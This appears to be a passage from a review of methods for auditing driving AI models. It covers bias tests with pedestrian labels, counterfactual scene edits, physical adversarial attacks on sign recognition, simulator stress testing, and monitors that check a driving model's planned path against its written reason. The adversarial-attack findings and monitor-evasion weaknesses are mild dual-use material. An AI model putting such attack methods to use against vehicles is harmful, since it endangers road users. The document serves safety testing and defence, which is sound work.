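| GPT-4o | Nearly 100% | Gaps of about half a point between some religions |

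The effect on Qwen-3 is too large to dismiss. Adding "female" lowered its stopping rate from 92% to 61%, so the decision changed from stopping to not stopping in at least about 970 of the 3,157 scenes. Some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age also had very low stopping rates.

The evidence against GPT-4o is much weaker. Its stopping rate was half a percentage point lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, a difference of only about 16 scenes. The researchers also compared many pairs of labels. The disability test alone has 14 versions of each scene, which make 91 pairs. Even if no label had any effect, four or five of those pairs would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

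Rates that are high and similar across groups don't show that a model is careful either. Every pedestrian in the text test was about to cross, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% for every group. Llama-3.1 may come close to doing this. Adding scenes in which the car should keep going would show whether the model can tell the two kinds of scene apart.

Reducing each answer to yes or no also hides some effects and magnifies others. A label that lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 60% doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it from 51% to 49% does. The researchers already had these probabilities, and comparing them directly would show how strongly each label affects each model.

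### Prejudice or fragility

A lower stop rate for disabled people looks like prejudice, but it may also arise because the added words made the description strange. In the scene, someone is about to walk across the road, which "paralysed" seems to contradict. A model might predict that the person will stay where she is, which could explain why "paralysed" had lower stop rates in all four models.

It does not explain Qwen-3's low rates for "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", which have no bearing on whether someone can cross. Merely mentioning disability cannot be the cause either, because Qwen-3 stopped most often when the description called the pedestrian "able-bodied", "nondisabled" or "normal", or said that the disability status was unclear. These comparisons make prejudice a more likely explanation, but "ADHD" is also odd in a traffic description, since a camera cannot see it and a car would be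 unlikely to produce that input on the road.

Adding irrelevant details or varying the wording would help to distinguish general fragility from prejudice. An auditor could say that the pedestrian has a blue umbrella, or describe the same disability in several ways. If the umbrella lowered the stop rate as much as "female" did, the model would be fragile in general. If the rate were lower only for certain groups, regardless of wording, prejudice would be the better explanation.

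Gender bias and fragility to unusual details are both faults, but they need different repairs. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering personal details out of the text before the model makes its decision. They show that instructions alone aren't enough, since the model that described the photographs mentioned gender 258 times even though the prompt told it to refer to pedestrians only by that word. A filter could prevent a decision based on gender, but a fragile model would still be vulnerable to other unusual details.

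Filtering could also remove information that a careful driver would use. A blind pedestrian may not see the car, and a child may run. The second assumption of matched testing fails here because the attribute should sometimes affect the decision. A rule of strict equality would count extra caution as bias, so a better requirement is that mentioning that a pedestrian is blind or a child must never make the car less likely to stop.

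None of the four models is a deployed driving system. Three have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, a size the researchers chose partly because larger models are hard to run inside a car. GPT-4o is larger but dates from 2024. A real car receives a stream of sensor data instead of five sentences, and other software may check the decision. The 10% figure is therefore not an estimate of how any robotaxi treats paralysed people. But Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 are the same size and behaved very differently, so a developer who plans to use such a model needs to test that specific model.

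### Why the image test is weaker

Testers can easily add a word to a written description, but they will struggle to find two photographs of the same street at the same moment with different pedestrians. So for models that take images, Yoldas and colleagues used what they call a self-consistency test. They asked each model whether the pedestrian in a photograph intended to cross, and whether the car had to stop for her to cross safely. When the model answered yes to both, they separately asked whether the car should stop and what gender, ethnicity or other attribute the pedestrian appeared to have. They then compared stop rates across the groups to which the model had assigned the pedestrians.

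Qwen-3-VL's answers had the car stop for 35% of the people it classified as women and 28% of those it classified as men. Qwen-2.5-VL's answers had the car stop for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and none of those it classified in the darkest group. SPHINX showed the opposite tendency, with the car stopping for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. LLaVA-NeXT's answers had the car stop for half of the people it classified as Indian and fewer than 4% of the people in most other groups.

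These gaps do not show that the guessed attribute caused the decision, because the photographs differ in other ways. Suppose a model rarely stops in dark photographs because the pedestrian is hard to make out, and also tends to guess that the people in them have dark skin. It would show a skin-tone gap even if skin tone had no effect on its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that this test is less robust than the text test and that the scene may influence the results.

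The preliminary questions were meant to make the scenes comparable, but the models' answers were too inconsistent for that. Every model had just output that the car needed to stop, yet the median stop rate was 30% for Qwen-3-VL, 15% for SPHINX, 8% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 1% for LLaVA-NeXT. This contradiction is a more serious fault than most of the gaps between groups, because it would make these models unfit for deciding when a car should stop even without those gaps.

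The test needs no human labels for ethnicity or disability, but it can't be used on a model that refuses to guess these traits. GPT-4o refused, so the researchers had to leave it out. A safeguard against profiling people can therefore prevent an auditor from checking whether a model discriminates.

### Editing a street scene until the decision changes

An image generator could supply the matched photographs that this test lacks. Researchers at Valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car-parts company Valeo, have used generators to edit driving scenes since 2022. They choose a different driving decision and use a program to search for a small edit that produces it, rather than choosing an attribute to change and observing the decision. The result is called a counterfactual explanation.

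Searching over individual pixels usually ends in an adversarial input, with changes too faint for people to see. That reveals a weakness in the model but not which object influenced it. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), therefore search only among images that a generator can draw. The generator G turns a list of numbers, z, into a street scene, and z₀ is the list for the original photograph. For a driving model M and a target decision y, the program looks for the z that minimises

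L_decision( M(G(z)), y ) + λ × L_dist( z, z₀ )

The first term is small when the model gives the target decision, and the second is small when the edited scene is close to the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. Because the generator learned from real street photographs, its images should stay near the data manifold, so a person can recognise what has changed.

STEEX also keeps the layout fixed. It divides the photograph into categories such as road, car and building, and changes only their appearance. It was used to explain a simple classifier that decided whether a car could move forward or had to stop. Changing the colour of traffic lights or switching brake lights on or off often changed the decision, as one would hope.

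Other edits exposed faults. The auditor can restrict the search to one category of object. When Jacob and colleagues allowed changes only to the traffic lights, turning a light green was enough to produce "move forward" even though a stopped car blocked the way. When they allowed changes only to buildings, green or red gleams on the façades could change the decision to "move forward" or "stop". Driving decisions should not depend on façades, so this is the kind of shortcut an audit needs to find.

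*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed layout. Its generator represents a scene as 40 blobs, each with its own position, size, shape and style, and most visible objects correspond to one or more blobs. The program can move, add or remove a car. It penalises every change to every blob, which favours edits that alter only a few objects.

In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the model did not choose "stop". Moving that car closer and making its lights clearer changed the decision. Adding brake lights to another vehicle also changed it, which the researchers had not expected. Reacting to the other vehicle is less clearly a fault than reacting to the coloured façades, because another driver's braking can signal danger.

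### How far to trust an edited scene

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on models with known differences. They trained three classifiers to predict whether a face was young, one using only the top of each portrait, one the middle and one the bottom. The method's edits mostly changed hair for the first classifier, wrinkles for the second, and facial hair and the neck for the third. This is good evidence that the edits reflect the particular model and not just the generator's tendencies.

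However, STEEX can find an edit that changes the decision for almost any image (it succeeded more than 99.5% of the time), so such an edit is not itself evidence of a fault. The auditor has to judge whether the change should have affected the decision. The façade examples show that the shortcut exists, but the paper doesn't report how often it changes a decision.

The edited scene may not be a true match either. OCTET has to redraw a photograph with the generator before editing it, and the redrawn version can lose details. In their supplementary material, Zemni and colleagues report that the model's decision stayed the same for 91.3% of redrawn images, so redrawing alone changed it for the other 8.7%. An auditor should therefore compare the edited image with the redrawn one as well as with the photograph, and discard cases in which redrawing alone changed the decision.

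### Whether people notice the bias

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help people find a planted bias. They trained a model to decide whether a car could turn right, but with a flaw that let cars on the left affect the decision too. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the model's decisions, and half also saw OCTET's edited versions. All forty then predicted the model's decisions on 12 new images, without explanations.

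The group that had seen the edits predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, against 52.5% for the control group, close to guessing. When the researchers asked what the volunteers had noticed about the model, 65% of the first group and none of the control group mentioned the left side. One volunteer suggested a possible cause, asking whether images had been mirrored during training without changing their labels.

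This result is much better than the one Adebayo and colleagues got with heatmaps, although the tasks were different. An edit shows that adding a car on the left changes the decision, whereas a heatmap can only highlight the car. About a third of the people who saw the edits still missed the flaw.

The study probably overstates how well people would do in a real audit. The researchers chose the images so that half of the model's decisions were wrong, which made its odd behaviour easier to notice. They also counted every answer that used the word "left", including some that listed cars on the left as one factor among several without calling it a problem.

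### Newer methods

Looking through edited images one by one is slow, and two people may interpret the same edit differently. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) automates this step. A vision-language model describes the difference between each original and its edited version, and a language model looks for patterns across the descriptions. GIFT then tests each proposed pattern with matched inputs, adding the suspected feature to images that lack it, removing it from images that have it, and measuring the average effect on the decision.

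In the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) applied GIFT to the flawed right-turn model. The language model proposed 13 explanations, including a wet road, many buildings and a bright dashboard. Most failed a preliminary check for correlation with the decision. Dense traffic in the left lane passed, and had a causal effect of a little under 50%, on a scale where 100% means the feature fully controls the decision. The list therefore included the planted flaw, but an auditor would still have had to recognise that traffic on the left should not prevent a right turn.

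The driving models in these studies were small image classifiers. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to a language model that plans highway driving from a written description of the traffic. The program calculates how the description would have to change to produce a different plan, then uses the result to guide a language model in rewriting the description, keeping it fluent and close to the original. A slight change in the position or speed of a nearby vehicle can turn a safe plan into a dangerous one. Cardiel and colleagues argue that such edits are a more reliable guide to the causes of a decision than the model's own written reasons.

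Edits can also change several things at once, which defeats the purpose of a matched test. For example, a program that edits a person's hair colour may also change their apparent gender. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that addresses this by learning separate directions for different visual features and changing the image along one direction at a time. The method is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier ones. In a test on railway vehicles, it revealed that a classifier was using the view of the tracks to tell freight cars from passenger cars. The paper does not test the method on driving decisions, where it could help an auditor change a pedestrian's skin tone without also changing her clothes or the light.

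### Rare scenes that realistic edits may not reach

Keeping edits realistic limits what they can test, because a generator can draw only what it has learned. OCTET's generator and the driving model that OCTET explained learned from closely related collections of photographs. If wheelchair users are almost absent from both collections, the search is unlikely to put one in the road. The auditor would then see many edits involving cars and traffic lights but none involving wheelchairs. The lack of wheelchair edits would not show that the model handles wheelchair users safely.

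The earlier crosswalk example has the same problem. A generator that faithfully reproduced its training scenes would change an empty road into one with a person on a crosswalk. Model f, which brakes for people, and model g, which brakes for crosswalks, would both switch to braking, so the auditor would get the same explanation for each. Model g fails to brake for a person where there is no crosswalk, but the generator would not produce that scene because its training data contained no examples of it.

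Larger edits help only up to a point. When Jacob and colleagues removed the penalty for distance in their tests on portraits, the images became less realistic and matched the originals less well. For the smile classifier, the share of edited portraits that a face-recognition program still matched to the same person fell from 97.6% to 65.2%. An edit that changes the person as well as the smile no longer isolates one cause. Bender and colleagues' method explicitly limits its edits, moving each feature only as far as the data supports.

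With text, by contrast, FairYield can put a paralysed pedestrian into any scene in a few words, but it is then unclear whether the model is reacting to the person or to an unusual description. DRIV-EX keeps its descriptions natural, but it works with highway traffic and is unlikely to generate a wheelchair user crossing a city street, so an auditor who needs to test that scene has to specify it herself.

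## Adversarial and simulated tests: searching for inputs on which driving models fail

Matched-input tests depend on an auditor thinking of the right scene. A search program can find some of these scenes by trying many, keeping those in which the driving model does badly, and searching similar scenes for worse failures. Developers need such programs because cars rarely meet dangerous scenes on ordinary roads.

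### How long it would take to wait

Suppose a car has a small probability r of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if testers see no fatal crash in n miles, they can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles per hour around the clock. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, the testers would have to record 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about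 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short of the 275 million needed, even if nobody had died. More common events require much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Developers take precautions and run tests before putting a car on the road, and these should count as evidence too. The post concedes that strong safety claims would still be hard to prove.

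Waiting for failures to appear in real driving takes even longer when they affect small groups of people. If a fleet has passed 300 wheelchair users without hitting one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one collision per hundred encounters.

### Altered signs and objects

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A sign classifier then read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. A different classifier misread a stickered sign in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

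Fooling a car would have been harder. The researchers had built both classifiers themselves, cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, and driven at no more than 20 mph. A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the programs that do this were not fooled. But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported fooling a detector as well, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful test on a commercial car's sign-recognition system.

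Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on production cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four recent car models that display stop signs or speed limits to the driver, using three published methods of altering a sign so that the car doesn't detect it. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, 28 had no effect, and the other two hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the alterations on research models.

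Part of the difference may be due to memory. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later and kept it there until they had passed its position. An alteration can hide a stop sign from such a car only if it works at every moment of the approach. When the researchers recalculated some earlier results to allow for this, success rates of 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign had it and the car without it was never fooled. Memory also has a drawback, since a car that detects a false sign even once will keep that in memory too.

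These tests show that an altered sign can cause a commercially sold car to fail. They are weak evidence that the other cars are safe, because the researchers made only three runs per combination, at 5 mph in sunshine. An alteration that works 60% of the time would fail in all three runs about 6% of the time. The results also don't show how often drivers will encounter such signs, which depends on how many people want to make them.

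Adding a second type of sensor doesn't always prevent adversarial attacks, even though lidar can't see what is printed on a surface. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several experiments in which attacks succeeded despite this defence. Objects made in 2021 evaded every tested detector that combined camera and lidar, a 2022 method defeated all eight perception programs in its test, and a 2024 study fooled camera, lidar and radar with a single object. In *Agent-OBJ* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues produced a pedestrian-like figure that both a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector tended to miss from several angles. They added the figure to recorded sensor data by computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would miss a physical dummy of the same shape.

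Most of these experiments tested only the detector. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a car, usually a simulated one, so it affects the model's next input. *AD²* (2026) notes that such tests are still rare in research on adversarial inputs. In its own tests, disturbing only some of the camera frames degraded the driving significantly.

### Familiar objects in strange positions

An image classifier can fail on an unaltered object shown in an unusual pose. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, at random angles and distances. A standard image classifier of the time recognised the median object in only 3.09% of these poses. Turning an object by eight to ten degrees could change a right answer to a wrong one. Of the poses the classifier got wrong, YOLOv3, a detector trained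 on different photographs, also got 75.5% wrong.

The 3% figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the poses. Random angles show many buses upside down or on their side, and random distances make many of them small, whereas most buses on a road are upright. But overturned buses exist, and the classifier also failed on real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions. An auditor can conclude that a car may not recognise a bus lying across its lane, but she needs accident records to find out how often a car will meet one.

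The fault was hard to repair. Adding the misclassified poses to the training data didn't help the classifier much with other objects of the same class, such as a different school bus.

### Weather, dirt and failing sensors

Testers can also corrupt recordings of ordinary drives. The nuScenes-C benchmark applies 27 kinds of corruption, such as snow and fog, to nuScenes recordings at five levels of severity. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that a new planner's average collision rate roughly doubled, from 0.08 on clean data to between 0.16 and 0.17 in artificial snow, rain and fog. The baseline planner's rate was between 0.30 and 0.36 in the same conditions.

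These are open-loop scores, meaning a program compares the planned path with the recording but the car never follows it. The planner therefore never has to recover from its own mistakes. As described earlier, some planners score well on such tests without using their cameras, so they will also seem robust to fog. An auditor should also run the test with the cameras blanked, and distrust a good fog score if the result hardly changes. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) lists newer benchmarks, including Bench2Drive-Robust, which tests corrupted inputs in closed-loop driving.

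Closed-loop results can be much worse. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a driving model completed all three runs in normal conditions but failed in 11 of 12 runs with wet ground, mud, sun or raindrops, by hitting something, oversteering or leaving the road. A fine-tuned version completed all 12, but 12 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%.

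Adding radar, which works in darkness, glare, rain and fog, should help in such conditions, but it may not make up for poor camera data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine the two sensors, disturbing the recorded data from one sensor at a time. Camera disturbances, some imitating dirt on the lens, badly degraded the models' performance even though the radar data was intact. Radar disturbances did less harm, and the researchers attribute this difference to the models' heavy dependence on camera data. An auditor therefore has to disturb the camera data to find out whether a car with radar will cope when its camera fails.

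### Unfamiliar scenes in a simulator

Simulators let testers build whole scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. CARLA is the most widely used simulator in driving research, but models are usually tested on the same kinds of CARLA scene they trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore introduced 17 new kinds, such as animals crossing the road and hay bales blocking it completely, and published tools for making more. Each of its 100 altered routes is paired with an ordinary route in the same place with the same traffic, so a difference in results is due to the alteration.

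The success rates of the seven tested models fell by 22.8% on average. The table shows the four best models and a rule-based program.

| Driving program | Information it receives | Success on ordinary routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
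| Rule-based program | Privileged data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based program's high score shows that a car could have handled nearly all the scenes. It doesn't show that rule-based programs handle unexpected scenes better, because the researchers had extended this one to cover the new scenes.

PlanT 2.0 is the most informative case because the simulator gives it the position of every object, so its drop of 27 points can't be due to missed detections. TransFuser++ had a similar fault. In one scene it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed and crashed, a failure that an audit of its detector alone would have missed.

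The worst results came from tests with a wall across the road, which in four cases out of five had a picture of a road printed on it. All four models in the table went from nearly perfect scores to zero, so they must have failed at the plain wall too. TransFuser++ failed even though its lidar could measure the distance to both kinds of wall. Painted walls are too rare to affect a crash rate much, but plain walls are worth testing because a model that drives into one may also drive into an overturned lorry.

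Scores have since risen. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a layer of software to existing driving models. On the benchmark, this layer raised the success rate of one model, AutoMoT, from 64% to 89%, averaged over ordinary and altered routes. The improvement also held on routes that were not used in development. However, the developers had extended their system to handle the benchmark's unusual conditions, so the higher score is weaker evidence of how it would handle scenes that nobody has prepared for. Published test conditions gradually become ordinary training material, so auditors need to keep making new ones.

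### Importance sampling

A benchmark like Fail2Drive can't provide a crash rate, because its designers decide how often each scene occurs. Importance sampling can. It makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then gives each resulting crash less weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated runs, and xᵢ describes what happens around the car in run i. The term c(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P is the probability of xᵢ in real traffic, and q is its probability in the simulator.

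Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times a car passes one, and the car hits her in 20% of those cases. The true crash rate is then one in 50,000 passes. A tester who simulated 10,000 ordinary passes would probably see no crash.

Instead, she makes the pedestrian step out in half of the runs. In 10,000 runs, the pedestrian steps out about 5,000 times, and about 1,000 of those runs end in a crash. The probability of stepping out is 0.0001 in real traffic and 0.5 in the simulator, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000, with a typical error of about 3%.

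In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimate that ordinary simulation needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs, where p is the crash rate and ε is the relative error in estimating it. At a crash rate of about 1 in 50,000, a 3% relative error would require about 55 million runs.

The estimate is only as accurate as P. If pedestrians actually step out once in every 1,000 passes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The car would still hit 20% of those who step out, and that figure may be more useful to an engineer than the estimated crash rate.

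The formula also requires q to be above zero for every event that could lead to a crash, because weighting cannot correct for scenes that the simulator never includes.

### Searching for dangerous traffic

The tester in the example already knew which event to make more common. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to find such events. It simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous, makes similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeats the process. They tried it on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway with six cars, and based the other drivers' behaviour on recordings of real traffic.

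The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, but it sometimes made the probability estimates only modestly more precise. For an event with a probability of about 12 in a million, the standard error after 100,000 runs was 9 in a million with the search and 14 in a million without it.

The program learned to box the test car in and to make the cars behind it drive 20% faster. It also found many sideswipes, because the researchers had measured the time to a collision from the centre of the test car, so a vehicle touching its side counted as closer than one touching its bumper. An auditor should check how a search measures danger before deciding that the crashes it found are typical.

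Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, looks for the most likely way to cause a crash. A program controls the other road users and learns by trial and error, with a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each improbable action. The result is a plausible crash scenario that an engineer can study. Its probability doesn't give the overall crash rate, because thousands of less likely scenarios may together be more probable than the most likely one.

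An experiment by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, illustrates why the penalty matters. They trained a program to control the eight cars nearest the test car and rewarded it only for crashes. In one crash it caused, three cars closed in on the test car together. Real drivers seldom cooperate like that, and perhaps no car could have escaped. O'Kelly and colleagues object to this type of search because developers can't tell which crashes to fix first from a list that doesn't show how likely each one is.

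Feng and colleagues' main method, published in *Nature*, combines learning with importance sampling. The other cars behave as in recorded traffic nearly all the time, and the program controls when one of them makes a dangerous move. On a simulated highway, the test car crashed about once in 310 runs of 400 metres with this method, compared with about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. Treating the first figure as a real crash rate would overstate the danger by a factor of about 20,000.

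With the weights applied, the two estimates agreed, and reaching the required precision took an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. The researchers checked this against 234 million runs in natural traffic, which is strong evidence that the weighting works. The same trained traffic also gave accurate results for another driving program, so testers don't need to repeat the training for every car.

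### Whether a simulated crash could happen

A search may find crashes that depend on faults in the simulator, such as cars that brake impossibly hard or pedestrians that look like plastic. Such crashes are as irrelevant to real driving as a classifier's response to scattered black pixels. Researchers can guard against this in several ways.

One way to keep the tests realistic is to limit what the search program may change. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the other drivers' behaviour close to a model learned from recordings of human traffic, and ranked the crashes by how likely they were in that traffic. This excludes wild behaviour, but it may also exclude drunk driving, which an auditor would want to test. O'Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that recordings of human traffic can't show how people behave around driverless cars.

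For images, testers can compare the simulator's pictures with photographs. Alcorn and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the best 30. The classifier recognised these in ordinary poses 83% of the time, compared with 77% for its usual test photographs, so poor rendering was unlikely to explain its failures on strange poses. They also matched 116 of their pictures to real photographs and judged that most would pass as real if shown alone.

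Fail2Drive uses a rule-based program to check whether a car could have avoided the crash, but Gerstenecker and colleagues don't argue that their results transfer directly to real roads.

Feng and colleagues came closest to real road driving. They drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic, so crashes with other vehicles injured nobody. The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, each track would have needed more than 20 million tests. The tests varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather, so they don't measure how the car would perform in fog.

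An auditor can also repeat a sample of simulated runs on a track with physical dummies. The sample should include runs in which the simulated car did well, because repeating only the crashes would expose false alarms but not a simulator that is too easy, such as one whose pedestrians always stand out clearly from the background. Investigations of real crashes can supply scenes that nobody thought to simulate.

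### Directing a search at groups of people

The searches by O'Kelly and Feng varied the behaviour of other vehicles. *Agent-OBJ* looked for a pedestrian-like figure that detectors would miss, but did not compare groups of people. An auditor could use the same tools to test whether a car is more dangerous to some people than to others, but would have to change the search objective.

Suppose wheelchair users are 1% of pedestrians, and a car is four times as likely to hit one as to hit anyone else in the same situation. A crash with another pedestrian is still about 25 times as likely as a crash with a wheelchair user, so a search for the most likely crash will nearly always find one involving somebody on foot.

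To compare groups of road users fairly, an auditor can choose the group before searching. For example, the auditor can run one search with wheelchair users and another with people on foot, then estimate the crash rate within each group. Importance sampling suits this well because its weights correct for how strongly each search favors scenarios likely to cause crashes. Comparing raw crash counts would be unfair, since a longer search finds more crashes.

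She can also turn the crashes into matched inputs by replacing the pedestrian in each one with someone from another group, keeping the path, speed and timing the same, and running the scene again. Fail2Drive's paired routes do something similar by replacing pedestrians with animals. She needs to start from crashes with both groups. If she starts only from scenes in which the car hit someone on foot, people on foot will seem to be in more danger merely because of how she chose the scenes.

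A gap found this way could still come from the simulator if it renders people on foot well and wheelchairs badly. An auditor could help rule this out by making Alcorn and colleagues' comparison separately for each group. This would require real photographs of wheelchair users, and the labels in the street datasets described earlier do not identify them.

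## Explanation tools applied to driving models

Even without planting a bias, researchers can test whether an explanation of a driving model is useful. For example, they can check whether it predicts that the car is about to leave the road.

### Heatmaps as an alarm

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built such an alarm for DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that steers a car from camera images. In normal driving, the network's heatmaps were hottest along the edges of the lane. Shortly before a failure, more of the heat was on the background.

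For each camera frame, ThirdEye makes a gradient heatmap for the steering angle, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the frame, and reduces it to a score. The researchers tried three scores: the average heat, the change in average heat since the previous frame, and the error when a second network, trained on heatmaps of normal driving, reconstructs the heatmap. ThirdEye takes the highest or average score in each second and raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold.

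The threshold comes from normal driving alone, so the developer doesn't need examples of crashes. The researchers recorded scores on sunny laps, fitted a probability curve to them, and set the threshold so that 95% of normal scores should fall below it.

ThirdEye was tested in a simulator at a constant 30 mph. Some laps had rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were new to the network. Others were sunny, but the network was faulty, for instance because its training data had wrong labels. The car failed 349 times in all. The table compares ThirdEye, using the change in average heat, with SelfOracle, an older program that uses only the camera images and raises an alarm when they seem unfamiliar.

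| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: failures predicted | ThirdEye: alarms that were correct | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye did much better than SelfOracle on the faulty networks, where the images looked normal and the fault was inside the model. In milder weather, it predicted no more failures than SelfOracle did. ThirdEye's predictions were almost as good three seconds before a failure as one second before. At 30 mph, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

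ThirdEye's main weakness is that, on average, more than half of its alarms were false. The 5% false-alarm rate for normal driving was chosen as a setting rather than measured. Even if ThirdEye met that rate exactly, it would raise a false alarm in one second out of twenty, or about three times a minute, which is more often than a robotaxi could stop.

The alarm can predict failures, but it also gives little indication of what is wrong or what the network is responding to. As the paper writes the formula for the change in average heat, the score would be zero if all the heat moved from the lane to the trees while the total stayed the same.

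### Checking the planned path against the written reason

Newer driving models generate a written reason for each planned path, which gives a monitor something more specific to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used a language model to check whether the path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 matched the manoeuvre in its written reason. The monitor raised an alarm if, for example, the reason was to stop but the path continued.

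The monitor's first version gave the judge only the path's coordinates, which caused many false alarms on bends. In one case, Alpamayo's reason was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. This was because the road curved right, and the car had moved left within its lane. Adding the lane's position from a map solved this problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor then found 21 of 26 mismatches instead of 18, and wrongly flagged 4 matching pairs instead of 15.

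Human reviewers judged 27% of the mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 3% of the matched ones. The improved monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, while the better version of SelfOracle flagged 3, with a similar number of false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not test ThirdEye, so the improved monitor's results can't be ranked against ThirdEye's.

The new monitor flagged the 7 unsafe paths but also 18 safe ones, so most of its alarms were still false if the aim is to find unsafe paths. Its advantage is that an engineer can read the contradiction and look for its cause.

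The test was also easier than real driving would be, because people screened the written reasons before the monitor ran, which nobody would do on the road. They removed 50 of the 150 reasons, mostly for describing things that were not in the scene, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths were removed with them.

### Explanations for passengers, developers and investigators

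In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) present three cases in which they think explanations would make driving safer. In the first, a display tells passengers what the car has detected and what it is about to do, so that they can intervene if something is wrong.

In the second case, researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted a passenger to press an emergency stop button.

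In the third, known as the Molly problem, an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose keeping a log of the car's actions and explanations. Investigators could use it to find out whether the car detected the girl, whether it stopped, and whether it called for help.

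These are good reasons to record and display what a car detects, but weaker reasons to generate explanations. The Tesla's display already showed the wrong speed limit. In the Molly case, the most useful evidence would be when the software detected the girl and when it applied the brakes, and a car can log both times directly.

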